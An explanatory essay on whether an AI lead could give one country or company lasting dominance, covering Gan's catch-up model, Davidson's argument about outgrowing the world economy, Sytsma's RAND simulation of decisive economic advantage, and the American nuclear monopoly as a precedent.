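All the lags so far are backward-looking lead times. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, contrasts these with the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. This gap is harder to estimate because it depends on the follower's future chips, staff and help from AI.

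The economist Li Gan models the forward-looking gap for a leader that pauses. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, splits the follower's progress into its own research and diffusion from the leader. In its simplest form the equation is:

dF_B/dt = a + δ(F − F_B)

The leader has capability F and the follower has capability F_B. The follower's own research raises its capability by a per month, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to progress from its own research when the leader stops.

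Suppose the follower is 6 points behind and has been improving by 1 point a month, so its lag is six months. Each month, 0.8 points of that improvement come from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research, so δ, the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, is about 13%. Now suppose the leader stops advancing.

| Months after the halt | Gap (points) | Follower's speed (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
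| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months. Closing the rest takes another six because the follower has less and less left to copy.

Gan's main scenario is similar, except that the follower's own research speeds up as its computing power grows and its AI improves. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and catches up with a halted leader in 12 months. The six and 12 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81% is the value that makes the model fit them, so none of these numbers is a measurement. In the simple version, if the follower caught up in 12 months, the diffusion share would be 94% for a four-month initial lag and 58% for an eight-month one.

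The result changes a lot if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. A follower six months behind then catches up with a paused leader in only 4.4 months, even with no diffusion, because it repeats the leader's six months of work with the larger stock of chips that both now own. So two followers with the same measured lag can pose very different threats, and an American rival with plenty of chips would catch up much faster than a Chinese one that depends on copying.

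Overtaking is also harder than catching up. Once the follower in the main scenario catches up, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader could stay ahead by devoting less than 1% of its computing power to research, compared with 50% when racing. The follower takes 12 months to catch up in this scenario. Halving the rate of diffusion would increase that to 14.9 months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would increase it to 13.5.

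The 12-month lead also shrinks as computing power grows. If both sides pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that secretly resumes after one year needs only 8.6 months to reach the leader's level, and one that resumes after two years needs only 5.7.

### Would the lags stay short in an explosion?

Chinese developers have stayed within 14 months of the frontier since 2023, and usually much closer, with a small fraction of America's computing power. This is good evidence that an early lead doesn't keep growing by itself as long as the leader sells its best models and its methods leak at the usual rate.

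An intelligence explosion would probably change both conditions. A company whose models were rapidly improving one another would have good reason to use its chips for research instead of serving customers, which would leave followers with fewer outputs to train on. Hiring would also help less once AI systems did most of the research. A three-month training run is a modest delay now, but it might then put a follower years' worth of progress further behind the leader. Gan's equation assumes that diffusion always closes the same share of the gap, however wide it gets. Bostrom's analogy of a cyclist who drops too far back and loses the leader's shelter may describe a very wide gap better.

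The usual measure of lag could also fail to show the change while it was happening. Suppose a follower was six months behind when the leader automated its research, and kept to its old pace. Half a year later, it would still be measured as six months behind, however wide the capability gap had become.

By then, though, the follower would have systems as good as those that automated the leader's research, and with enough chips it could start an explosion of its own. Because lags are short today, several developers would probably reach that point within months of one another, but how many could keep up would depend on their chips. The other large American companies are best placed to keep up because they have the shortest lags and the most computing power. Most Chinese developers would start later and run far fewer automated researchers, so one country might end up with the advantage even if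 no single company could hold it.

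## One country outgrowing the rest of the world

A country that led in AI might be able to dominate the others without attacking them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively argues that it could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing its economy faster than everyone else, until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. He leaves military force out of the argument, although rivals might well use it if they saw that they were losing their influence.

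### Why the bigger economy pulls away

In recent history, national economies have grown roughly exponentially. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grow at the same rate, that ratio will be the same in a hundred years. Davidson expects this growth pattern to change once machines can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more chips and robots to do that work, which would produce more output to spend, so its growth rate would rise as its economy grew.

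He models this with a hyperbola:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is the time in years, and k is the strength of the feedback from size to growth. An economy of size Y grows at a rate of kY, so one that is twice as big grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.05 and two countries start at sizes 2 and 1, with no trade or copying between them. The larger one initially grows at 10% a year and the smaller at 5%.

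| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger one's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | 99% |

In the equation, the larger economy becomes infinite in year 10. The smaller one is then just reaching size 2, where the larger one started, so it has been ten years behind the whole time. As with two AI projects on the same path, faster growth widens the gap in size but doesn't change how many years the smaller economy is behind.

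Real growth would have to level off before year 10, and the outcome depends on how. If both countries went back to growing at the same rate in year 5, the larger one would keep its 75% share. If a physical limit capped every economy at size 20, the larger one would reach it in year 9 and the smaller one would catch up in year 19. A limit on the growth rate would be much better for the leader, which would reach the maximum rate ten years before its rival and keep growing faster until the rival reached it too.

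Davidson gives an example in which the leader starts 50% larger than its rival, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3% a year. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large as its rival and produces over 99% of their combined output.

Doubling every two years means growing by about 41% a year, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists expect nothing like that. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that a fully automated economy would grow by about 18% a year. It also mentions a survey in which AI experts forecast growth of only about 5% in 2050 under a scenario of rapid progress. A 14-year lead would make the leader ten times as large as its rival at 18% growth, but only twice as large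 at 5%.

### Trade, allies and the fifty per cent threshold

The equation treats each country as isolated from the others. Countries that trade heavily grow more like one large economy, and the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. He doubts that the United States could get there by bargaining with other countries one at a time, because its share of world output would shrink towards nothing without a deal, leaving it too weak to demand good terms.

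This calculation assumes that every country gets the new technology at once. If they don't, a bloc with 75% of today's output might still lose to a country with 25% and much better AI. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns countries that have no frontier AI developer against cutting themselves off from American AI. Their firms would have to compete without it against foreign firms that had it, so their governments would have to protect more and more industries. People there might keep getting richer by today's standards, but they would have less and less that the countries leading in AI wanted to buy.

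The leader could also form a bloc of its own. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output. Losing Australia alone would end that majority. In his equation, the bloc's output would have to grow about 400-fold before its share reached 90%, while a bloc that started with 60% would need only 16-fold growth.

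The junior partners in such a bloc would have reason to worry. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of an economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. Davidson replies that they might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make promises that nobody could break. He finds it more convincing that a common ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

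A government's power over its own economy doesn't protect its allies, though. In the bloc above, the United States alone would produce almost half of the output, so it could join with any one partner and outgrow the others in the same way.

Leaving the world economy would also reduce a country's output, because no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and without them the United States would have to rediscover ASML's methods. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would keep that share, so it could threaten to leave and demand a favourable deal, or it could withdraw gradually. Once economies are doubling every year or even every week, he thinks, a few weeks of slower growth may seem a small sacrifice for dominance.

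How much leaving would slow the leader depends heavily on timing. Growth in his equation depends on output, so cutting output to a third makes the remaining growth take three times as long. For the larger economy in the worked example, leaving in year 0 would add 20 years, while leaving in year 9 would add only two. But waiting until year 9 would give everyone else nine more years to copy the leader. The assumption that everyone suffers equally is also doubtful. ASML could refuse the leader's terms and wait for a second country to develop equally good AI.

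### From a quarter of world output to 70%

To outgrow the rest of the world, a single country would first have to produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might do so because Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. A similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

He multiplies American output by eight and holds everyone else's constant, because multiplying America's 25% share by eight would give 200%. The ratio of American output to everyone else's rises from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives America 8/11 of world output, or about 73%. The same calculation raises China's ratio from 1:4 to 8:4, which gives it two thirds of world output.

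The arithmetic is correct, though the precedent is weaker than it looks. Davidson attributes the eightfold rise to the Industrial Revolution, but his figures cover four centuries, and Britain began to industrialise only in the late eighteenth century, more than halfway through that period. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain already had about 3% of world output in 1700, and its output rose almost threefold relative to everyone else's by 1900. The same rise would leave the United States with just under half of world output. An economy with 1% of world output also has far more room to outgrow the others than one that starts with 25%.

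### Copying the leader

Britain's lead is more useful as evidence about copying, which Davidson considers the strongest objection to his argument. Copying helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States for decades.

Britain tried to keep its textile technology from spreading abroad. A law of 1719 forbade anyone to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad, and from 1774 Parliament banned exports of textile machinery. Skilled workers left anyway. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had machines spinning cotton in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. Smugglers took machines and drawings out of the country, and British machine makers complained that they were losing customers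 because of the ban. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, about a century after the first water-powered cotton mills, and Germany's had roughly caught up by 1913. Countries that didn't industrialise were much slower to catch up, and many still haven't. Income per person was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali in 1800, and is about 25 times as high today, according to Coefficient Giving. Hanson's observation that the gains from industry spread more evenly than those from farming holds for Britain's neighbours, but the gains can take much longer to reach countries like Mali.

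In the early twentieth century, Britain governed nearly a quarter of the world's people while producing only about 8% of world output at home. Most of its colonies became independent within a few decades of 1945, but the income gap between them and Britain lasted much longer. So a country with good enough technology can dominate much of the world without producing half of the world's output, but its dominance may not last as long as its advantage in wealth.

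Coefficient Giving expects AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries even if the poor ones follow the same path a few years later. They would lag partly because automation pays off sooner where wages are high. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not if it replaces a worker in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, who earns $2,000. With a ten-year lag, average income in developing countries after 25 years would be about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. The gap would close again if the AI boost then faded everywhere, but not if growth stayed high worldwide.

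A government that wanted to keep AI technology to itself would have to restrain its own companies. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their systems' labour abroad. An American AI might instruct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany too. The factories would be in Germany whoever kept most of the profit. If only one company sold such AI, that company might keep most of it, but if several competed, the German firm might.

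Banning these sales would make Americans poorer in the short run, and many of them would dislike shutting out fellow democracies. Davidson therefore thinks that the United States could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort. In his view, the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized the government might also try it.

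American policy in 2026 has both promoted and restricted foreign access to American technology. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* examines whether AI will split the world's economies as the Industrial Revolution did, and includes technology exports among the administration's ways of achieving dominance. These exports may well make America richer and more influential, but they also give other countries something to copy. Leicht describes how the government delayed foreign access to one of Anthropic's models, then used export controls to cut off global access to another. This shows that a government can act quickly against a few AI companies, but stopping thousands of manufacturers from selling robots would be much harder.

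Kokotajlo's point that leaks and spying wouldn't speed up along with research also applies to copying products. If the leader's technology improves a hundred times faster than usual, a robot might be obsolete before foreign engineers finish taking it apart. But a country with AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy much faster than human engineers. The effect of diffusion therefore depends largely on how far the follower's AI lags behind, and on whether the leader will sell it better AI.

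### Spreading AI through the home economy

Davidson's argument concerns technology spreading from one country to another, which shrinks a lead. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies how a country can gain a lead as technology spreads within it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that have uses in most industries, inventing the technology first matters less than adopting it across the whole economy.

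In Ding's account, Britain gained its lead because it had many mechanics and engineers who could bring machinery into one trade after another. Some of them learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. The United States later pulled ahead with machine tools and interchangeable parts, even though Germany led in chemistry. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he claims to explain only how technology contributed to Britain's rise.

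*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory is mainly useful in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. David Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up largely because it had too few people, a problem China doesn't have. Ding answers that economic size and efficiency matter more than population. Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, whereas China's is now about 65%.

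Ding thinks that the United States is well placed to spread AI through its economy and that its policymakers worry too much about leaks. If he is right, a rival that steals an AI model still lacks the workforce to use it well, so a lead may be harder to copy than Davidson fears. But a lead would also take longer to build, because the technologies Ding studied took decades to raise productivity. If AI takes that long too, a six-month lead won't be enough for one country to outgrow the rest of the world.

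AI might be different because it can do some of the engineers' work itself. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in their review whether AI could drive its own spread by replacing workers and replicating itself. If so, a country without enough engineers could rent AI to do some of the engineering. This would help followers at least as much as the leader, if someone was willing to sell them access.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep rising fast, but think society will transform more slowly because people and organisations take longer to change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They see such delays as changeable and want to find out how to make trials faster.

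If organisational change limits growth to around 5% a year, a one-year lead in AI is worth only about 5% of output, which is too little for the leader to outgrow the rest of the world. But the limits might be looser for a country that reformed its institutions quickly, and it could get further ahead of those that didn't, much as Ding's account would predict. The limits might also vary by industry, since a factory that AI designs and robots build from scratch has fewer established practices to change than a hospital does.

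Kapoor and colleagues also question whether AI can yet automate research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that AI agents had produced in an open-ended test, and Kapoor and colleagues think AI does much better on tasks with easily checked answers. This evidence is more about when full automation might arrive than about what would happen after it, which is where Davidson's argument starts. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argues for treating AI as a normal technology but makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Davidson's scenario would probably involve such a discontinuity.

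### Making a temporary lead permanent in space

In the worked example, the smaller economy catches up because both countries face the same ceiling on output. Davidson points out that a leader could avoid this by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest might produce up to a billion times as much, if it had enough raw materials. Its rivals might eventually learn to make everything it could make, but they would still have only a tiny share of the energy.

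The leader's advantage could last even if it took only its economic share of the solar system's energy. Suppose better technology has given it 90% of world output, and followers would normally catch up once technology stopped improving. If it takes 90% of the solar system's energy while it's ahead, it can keep its 90% of output after they have copied all its technology.

It's less clear whether a country with 60% of world output could take 90% or more. That would require a large first-mover advantage, and other countries would have strong reasons to resist, though the leader might promise to respect their sovereignty on Earth. Davidson says economic dominance doesn't break any international norms. Taking most of the solar system would probably break them, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space. The leader would also have to build an industry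 in space before it lost its lead.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks it unlikely that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, then protect it by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental work, because its AI systems would do far more of it than people could.

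A company trying to outgrow the rest of the world would still need factories, machines and robots. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive capital at about $400 trillion, far too much for any company to buy. He imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the equipment could build a copy of itself every month, nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

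The result is extremely sensitive to both the doubling time and the length of the lead. Davidson originally guessed that equipment would take about a year to double soon after the arrival of human-level AI. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that counting should start at the end of the software explosion, when the AI would be much more capable, and so he came to think success was more plausible. But the second-longest lead by a single AI model in recent years lasted only a little over three months. With a three-month lead and monthly doublings, the company would have $8 trillion, or 2% of the world's capital.

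A company has one advantage over a country in that it can more easily stop its own people from making sales that help competitors. But as it grew, it would still depend on a government that could tax it, break it up or take it over. That government would have strong reasons to act before the company outgrew the rest of the world, because so many factories could also produce weapons.

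## RAND's simulation of lasting and passing leads

Davidson's argument depends on the size of whole economies. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma instead splits a country's advantage into its leads in AI technology, AI use and hardware, and models when these leads keep one another growing and when they fade.

Sytsma uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap between leader and follower until the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time. Such an advantage falls short of capture, because a much richer country can't necessarily give orders to a poorer one, and a big enough shock could end it.

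### How the leads feed one another

The model has two economies and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is at raising productivity. The deployment gap, z, is how much more labour the leader gets from using AI across its economy. The hardware gap, h, is its lead in chips, data centres and power. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

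While the leader's head start lasts, each gap also gets a boost from outside the model. After the boost has faded, the equations are:

dx/dt = λ_x x + β min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z − τ max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μy + λ_h h

Here y is the income gap, and λ and β have different meanings from those in the equation for software research. Better technology makes AI worth using in more places (ρ). Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve the technology (β), but only as far as there is hardware to run it. Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If deployment gets ahead of hardware, the shortage slows further deployment (τ). The three λs describe how each gap changes by itself. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower imitates and invests, and if it is positive, the gap grows faster as it widens.

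The income gap also depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. If investment responds quickly, y is x + z, or x + h when hardware is the limit. If investment responds slowly, a leader that is twice as productive starts with only about 1.6 times the follower's income and approaches double over many years. Fast or slow investment, with or without a hardware shortage, gives four cases.

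In the simplest case, with fast investment and plenty of hardware, a lead fades if both of these conditions hold:

λ_x + λ_z < 0, and λ_x × λ_z > β × ρ

The first condition means that the technology and deployment gaps, taken together, tend to shrink on their own. The second means that this tendency is stronger than what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, the loop in which technology increases deployment and deployment improves technology. If β × ρ is larger, each gap rebuilds the other faster than imitation can close them.

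In this model, a lead of any size fades away if the two conditions hold and grows without limit if they fail. The model has no counterpart to Bostrom's comparison of lead time with takeoff time.

### One lead that fades and one that grows

Sytsma gives example settings for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", AI progress runs into limits and the links between the gaps are weak. In the "development flywheel", the links are very strong, although each gap would shrink without them.

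| Parameter | What it controls | Scaling wall | Development flywheel | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ_x | What the technology gap does by itself | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_z | What the deployment gap does by itself | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | What the hardware gap does by itself | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
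| ρ | How much technology increases deployment | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How much a hardware shortage slows deployment | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much income speeds up hardware growth | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.003 to 0.1 |

For the scaling wall, the lead fades because λ_x × λ_z (0.0625) is larger than β × ρ (0.005). For the flywheel, it grows because λ_x × λ_z (0.04) is smaller than β × ρ (0.81).

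In both examples the leader gains 0.5 a year in each gap for six months. That leaves all three gaps at about 0.25 and the leader's income 65% above the follower's. If the boost then stops at once (Sytsma lets it fade gradually), the equations with fast investment give these results:

| Years after the head start | Income ratio, scaling wall | Income ratio, development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
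| 5 | 1.19 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 22 |
| 15 | 1.02 | 790 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1.8 million |

In the flywheel example, hardware becomes the limit almost immediately, because deployment would otherwise grow much faster than the hardware to run it. A richer leader can then buy more hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves its technology and raises its income further. When hardware is the limit, a lead grows if β × μ is greater than λ_x × (λ_h + μ). In this example the two values are 0.09 and 0.02, so the lead grows. A hardware shortage slows the leader down, but it can also protect the lead, because the follower faces the same shortage with less income to buy hardware.

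The 1.8 million figure shows a limit of the model. Because the gaps are logarithms, the income ratio squares every time the gap doubles, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000. No real economy could keep that up for long. The equations are better for showing whether a small lead starts to grow than for predicting how large it becomes.

### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing every parameter independently, with all values in its range equally likely. Each run covered 20 years. There were 500 runs for each combination of four head starts (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) and two speeds of investment.

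A run counts as a "DEA-100" if the gap is in a diverging regime and the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. To reach that from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent 10% of its income on AI hardware, the follower would need ten years' total output to match one year of that spending. Lowering the threshold to 50 times raises the share of qualifying runs by only about one percentage point, because a diverging gap grows quickly from 50 to 100 times.

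About 51% of all runs reached DEA-100. In another 28%, the gap was growing but had not reached DEA-100, and in the remaining 21%, the lead was fading.

| Head start | DEA-100 share, fast investment | DEA-100 share, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

With a longer head start, more runs reach the threshold in time, but the share in which the lead fades stays between 20% and 24%, as the stability conditions would suggest.

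The middle 28% of runs are hard to call decisive, because after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% above the follower's. Sytsma's definition requires that the follower can't restore the balance on any relevant timescale, but the simulation counts a run as decisive if the gap tends to grow, however slowly.

Each share measures how much of a chosen set of assumptions produces a given result, not the probability that AI will lead to dominance. Different assumptions would change the shares. Sytsma based some of the ranges on evidence, taking the one for λ_z from the spread of smartphones and the one for λ_h from how long chip factories and data centres take to build. There was no evidence to use for β and ρ, which determine whether the flywheel turns, so Sytsma let them take any value from 0 to 1.

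### Does dominance need an intelligence explosion?

Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. In the simulation, an explosion occurs when λ_x is above zero, which means a better technology position speeds up its own improvement relative to the follower. Of the 2,024 runs that reached DEA-100, 1,942 had an explosion. Another 80 reached it through hardware reinvestment, and two through the development flywheel alone.

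Sytsma's online summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to DEA-100 of about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 without one. The fastest runs reached it in about three years.

The 96% share for explosions depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λ_x. All values from −0.30 to 0.50 were equally likely, so about 62.5% of the runs were set to have an explosion before the simulation started. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 78% reached DEA-100, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500. If Sytsma had drawn λ_x only from the negative part of the range, the share of all runs reaching DEA-100 would have been around 5% instead of 51%.

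Dominance without an explosion is possible in the model, but it is rare and needs unusually strong links between income, hardware and learning. The summary suggests that China's ability to deploy AI and build infrastructure at scale could give it an advantage even without the best models. The simulation doesn't test this, because it never puts one economy ahead in technology and the other ahead in deployment.

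"Sufficient" is also too strong. In the simplest case, a positive λ_x guarantees a growing gap, because λ_z is always negative and the second condition must then fail. But about a fifth of the explosion runs didn't reach DEA-100 in 20 years, and every explosion lasted the full 20 years because the parameters never change. If a follower is on the same path a fixed time behind, a λ_x of 0.5 means the leader's rate of progress rises by 65% a year, so after two decades it would be progressing about 22,000 times as fast as at the start. The bottlenecks that could end a software explosion would presumably set in long before then.

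A short explosion may leave only a passing lead. Suppose that x starts at 0.25, that λ_x is 0.5 for one year and −0.14 afterwards, and that the other links have no effect. The leader's technology goes from 28% better than the follower's to 51% better in the first year, then falls to 23% better over the next five. The lead would last only if the other loops sustained it or the leader used it to stop the follower.

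The upper end of the range for λ_x is questionable too. It comes from Forethought's estimate that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma takes a fourfold speed-up and assumes that half of software progress matters here and that a quarter of the extra speed lasts as a gap between the countries. This gives about 0.5 a year. But that figure is a fixed difference in speed, which would add 0.5 to the gap every year. The model instead multiplies it by the current gap, so a gap of 0.25 grows by only 0.125 a year and a gap of 4 grows by 2 a year. The model therefore understates the leader's gains early on and overstates them later.

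Sytsma's simulation may exclude fast imitation. Its lowest λ_x, −0.30, gives the quickest catch-up, halving a technology gap in a little over two years. That value reflects the rate at which research in general goes out of date, usually put at 15% a year. In Gan's scenario, diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month, which halves it in six and a half months. Gan's figure isn't a measurement either, and a capability index isn't the same as the quality of a whole economy's technology. But Chinese developers' lag of around half a year suggests that AI models, at least, can spread much faster than Sytsma allows.

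Gan's rate corresponds to a λ_x of about −1.28 a year. With that value and no other change, the development flywheel example stops diverging. The lead still takes about 25 years to halve, so the follower avoids ruin but catches up only slowly.

### What the follower can do

Sytsma also restarted each DEA-100 run from the moment the leader's income reached five times the follower's, and let the follower take countermeasures. *Full-stack denial* represents measures such as tight controls on advanced chips and their supply chains. The medium version lowers λ_x by 0.04 and λ_h by 0.02, cuts β and μ by a fifth, and makes hardware shortages 40% more restrictive. *Ecosystem containment* represents attempts to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, procurement rules and restrictions on vendors. The medium version cuts ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth, and lowers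 λ_z by 0.02. For both measures, the weak version's changes are half as large as the medium version's, and the strong version's are one and a half times as large.

| Policy | Strength | DEA-100 avoided, explosion | DEA-100 avoided, no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
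| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a lead that grows through income and hardware, although the last column covers only about 80 runs. When strong denial fails to prevent a DEA-100, it still delays the outcome by an average of 6.9 years in runs without an explosion, but by only 1.3 years in runs with one. Containment has little effect in either case.

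Against an explosion, strong denial prevents a DEA-100 about a quarter of the time if the follower starts early, but the success rate falls quickly as the gap widens. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. This is less clear without an explosion, because strong denial then works about equally well across the earlier starting points. At the fivefold gap, tripling the strength of denial also triples its success rate.

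The policies do poorly against an explosion partly because their assumed effects are small. Strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, while the sampled values go up to 0.5, so most explosions continue almost unchanged. Measures that cut λ_x by 0.3 would presumably do far better, if any exist.

Delay also matters in the model for a rather artificial reason. A late policy fails mostly because the leader is already close to the 100-fold line. Once the head start has faded, multiplying every gap by ten doesn't change whether a policy shrinks the gaps. The model leaves out better, real-world reasons to hurry. A leader with five times the follower's income could retaliate, find other suppliers or buy off the follower's allies.

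It's also unclear how a follower would impose denial. At present the leader, the United States, restricts China's access to chips. A follower could do the same only if it controlled something the leader couldn't replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. The model has no third countries, so it can't show what would happen if they took sides.

### If people still matter

Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can. An economy's labour is then its human workers plus its AI, with each unit of AI worth between one and 16 people. More AI always raises output, and a shortage of people never limits it.

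Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume the opposite, that production is a chain of tasks that can't easily replace one another. They estimate that automation caused around half of past economic growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. But the tasks left to people become weak links that hold back the rest of production. According to a Princeton summary (2026), AI might still produce explosive growth in their model, but with a 75-year delay. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

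The deployment gap depends heavily on how well AI can substitute for people. Suppose the leader has AI equal to 99 extra workers per person and the follower has AI equal to one. If AI and people are perfect substitutes, the leader has 100 units of labour per person and the follower has 2, a 50-fold gap. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, Sytsma's more general formula gives the leader 0.99 and the follower 0.5. The gap is then less than twofold because human work limits both economies and more AI barely helps the leader.

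Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage remains possible when AI is an imperfect substitute for people, but that analysis covers elasticities above 1, where AI can still replace people fairly easily, while Jones and Tonetti set theirs below 1. Even with an elasticity below 1, weak links wouldn't block every route to dominance in Sytsma's model, because better technology also raises human workers' output, though a hundredfold increase is doubtful.

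Weak links may also disappear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually automates every task that growth depends on. The paper itself predicts that checking AI's work will be the last weak link, so a final 1% of human oversight could hold back the other 99%. If so, a country that checked its AI less might grow faster, but at the risk of losing control of it.

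Sytsma leaves that risk out, assuming that AI does what its operators intend and that nobody misuses it. Gan's model includes a monthly chance of catastrophe or loss of control. In its scenario, two countries racing at full speed have an 80% chance of a catastrophe by the time the first completes its takeoff, compared with 27% if both first pause for a year while continuing their safety research. These figures depend on forecasters' judgments that Gan used as inputs. But even with a much smaller risk, some leaders would lose control of their AI during the ten years that a typical explosion run takes to reach DEA-100.

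## The American nuclear monopoly and the proposal to deter an AI one

Sytsma's simulation and Davidson's argument about growth both leave out military force. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within four weeks. No other country had such a weapon until the Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted 49 months, one of the longer leads on Bostrom's list, but the United States did not stop the Soviet project or take control of the world in that time.

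### A small arsenal

The American stockpile stayed tiny for most of the monopoly. The American figures below come from declassified government records, and the Soviet ones are estimates.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

The bombs were also hard to use. In 1947 none of them were assembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. About thirty aircraft could carry them. These were all based at one airfield in New Mexico and needed airfields overseas to reach Soviet targets. By the time the United States had enough bombs to attack dozens of cities, the Soviet test was only about a year away.

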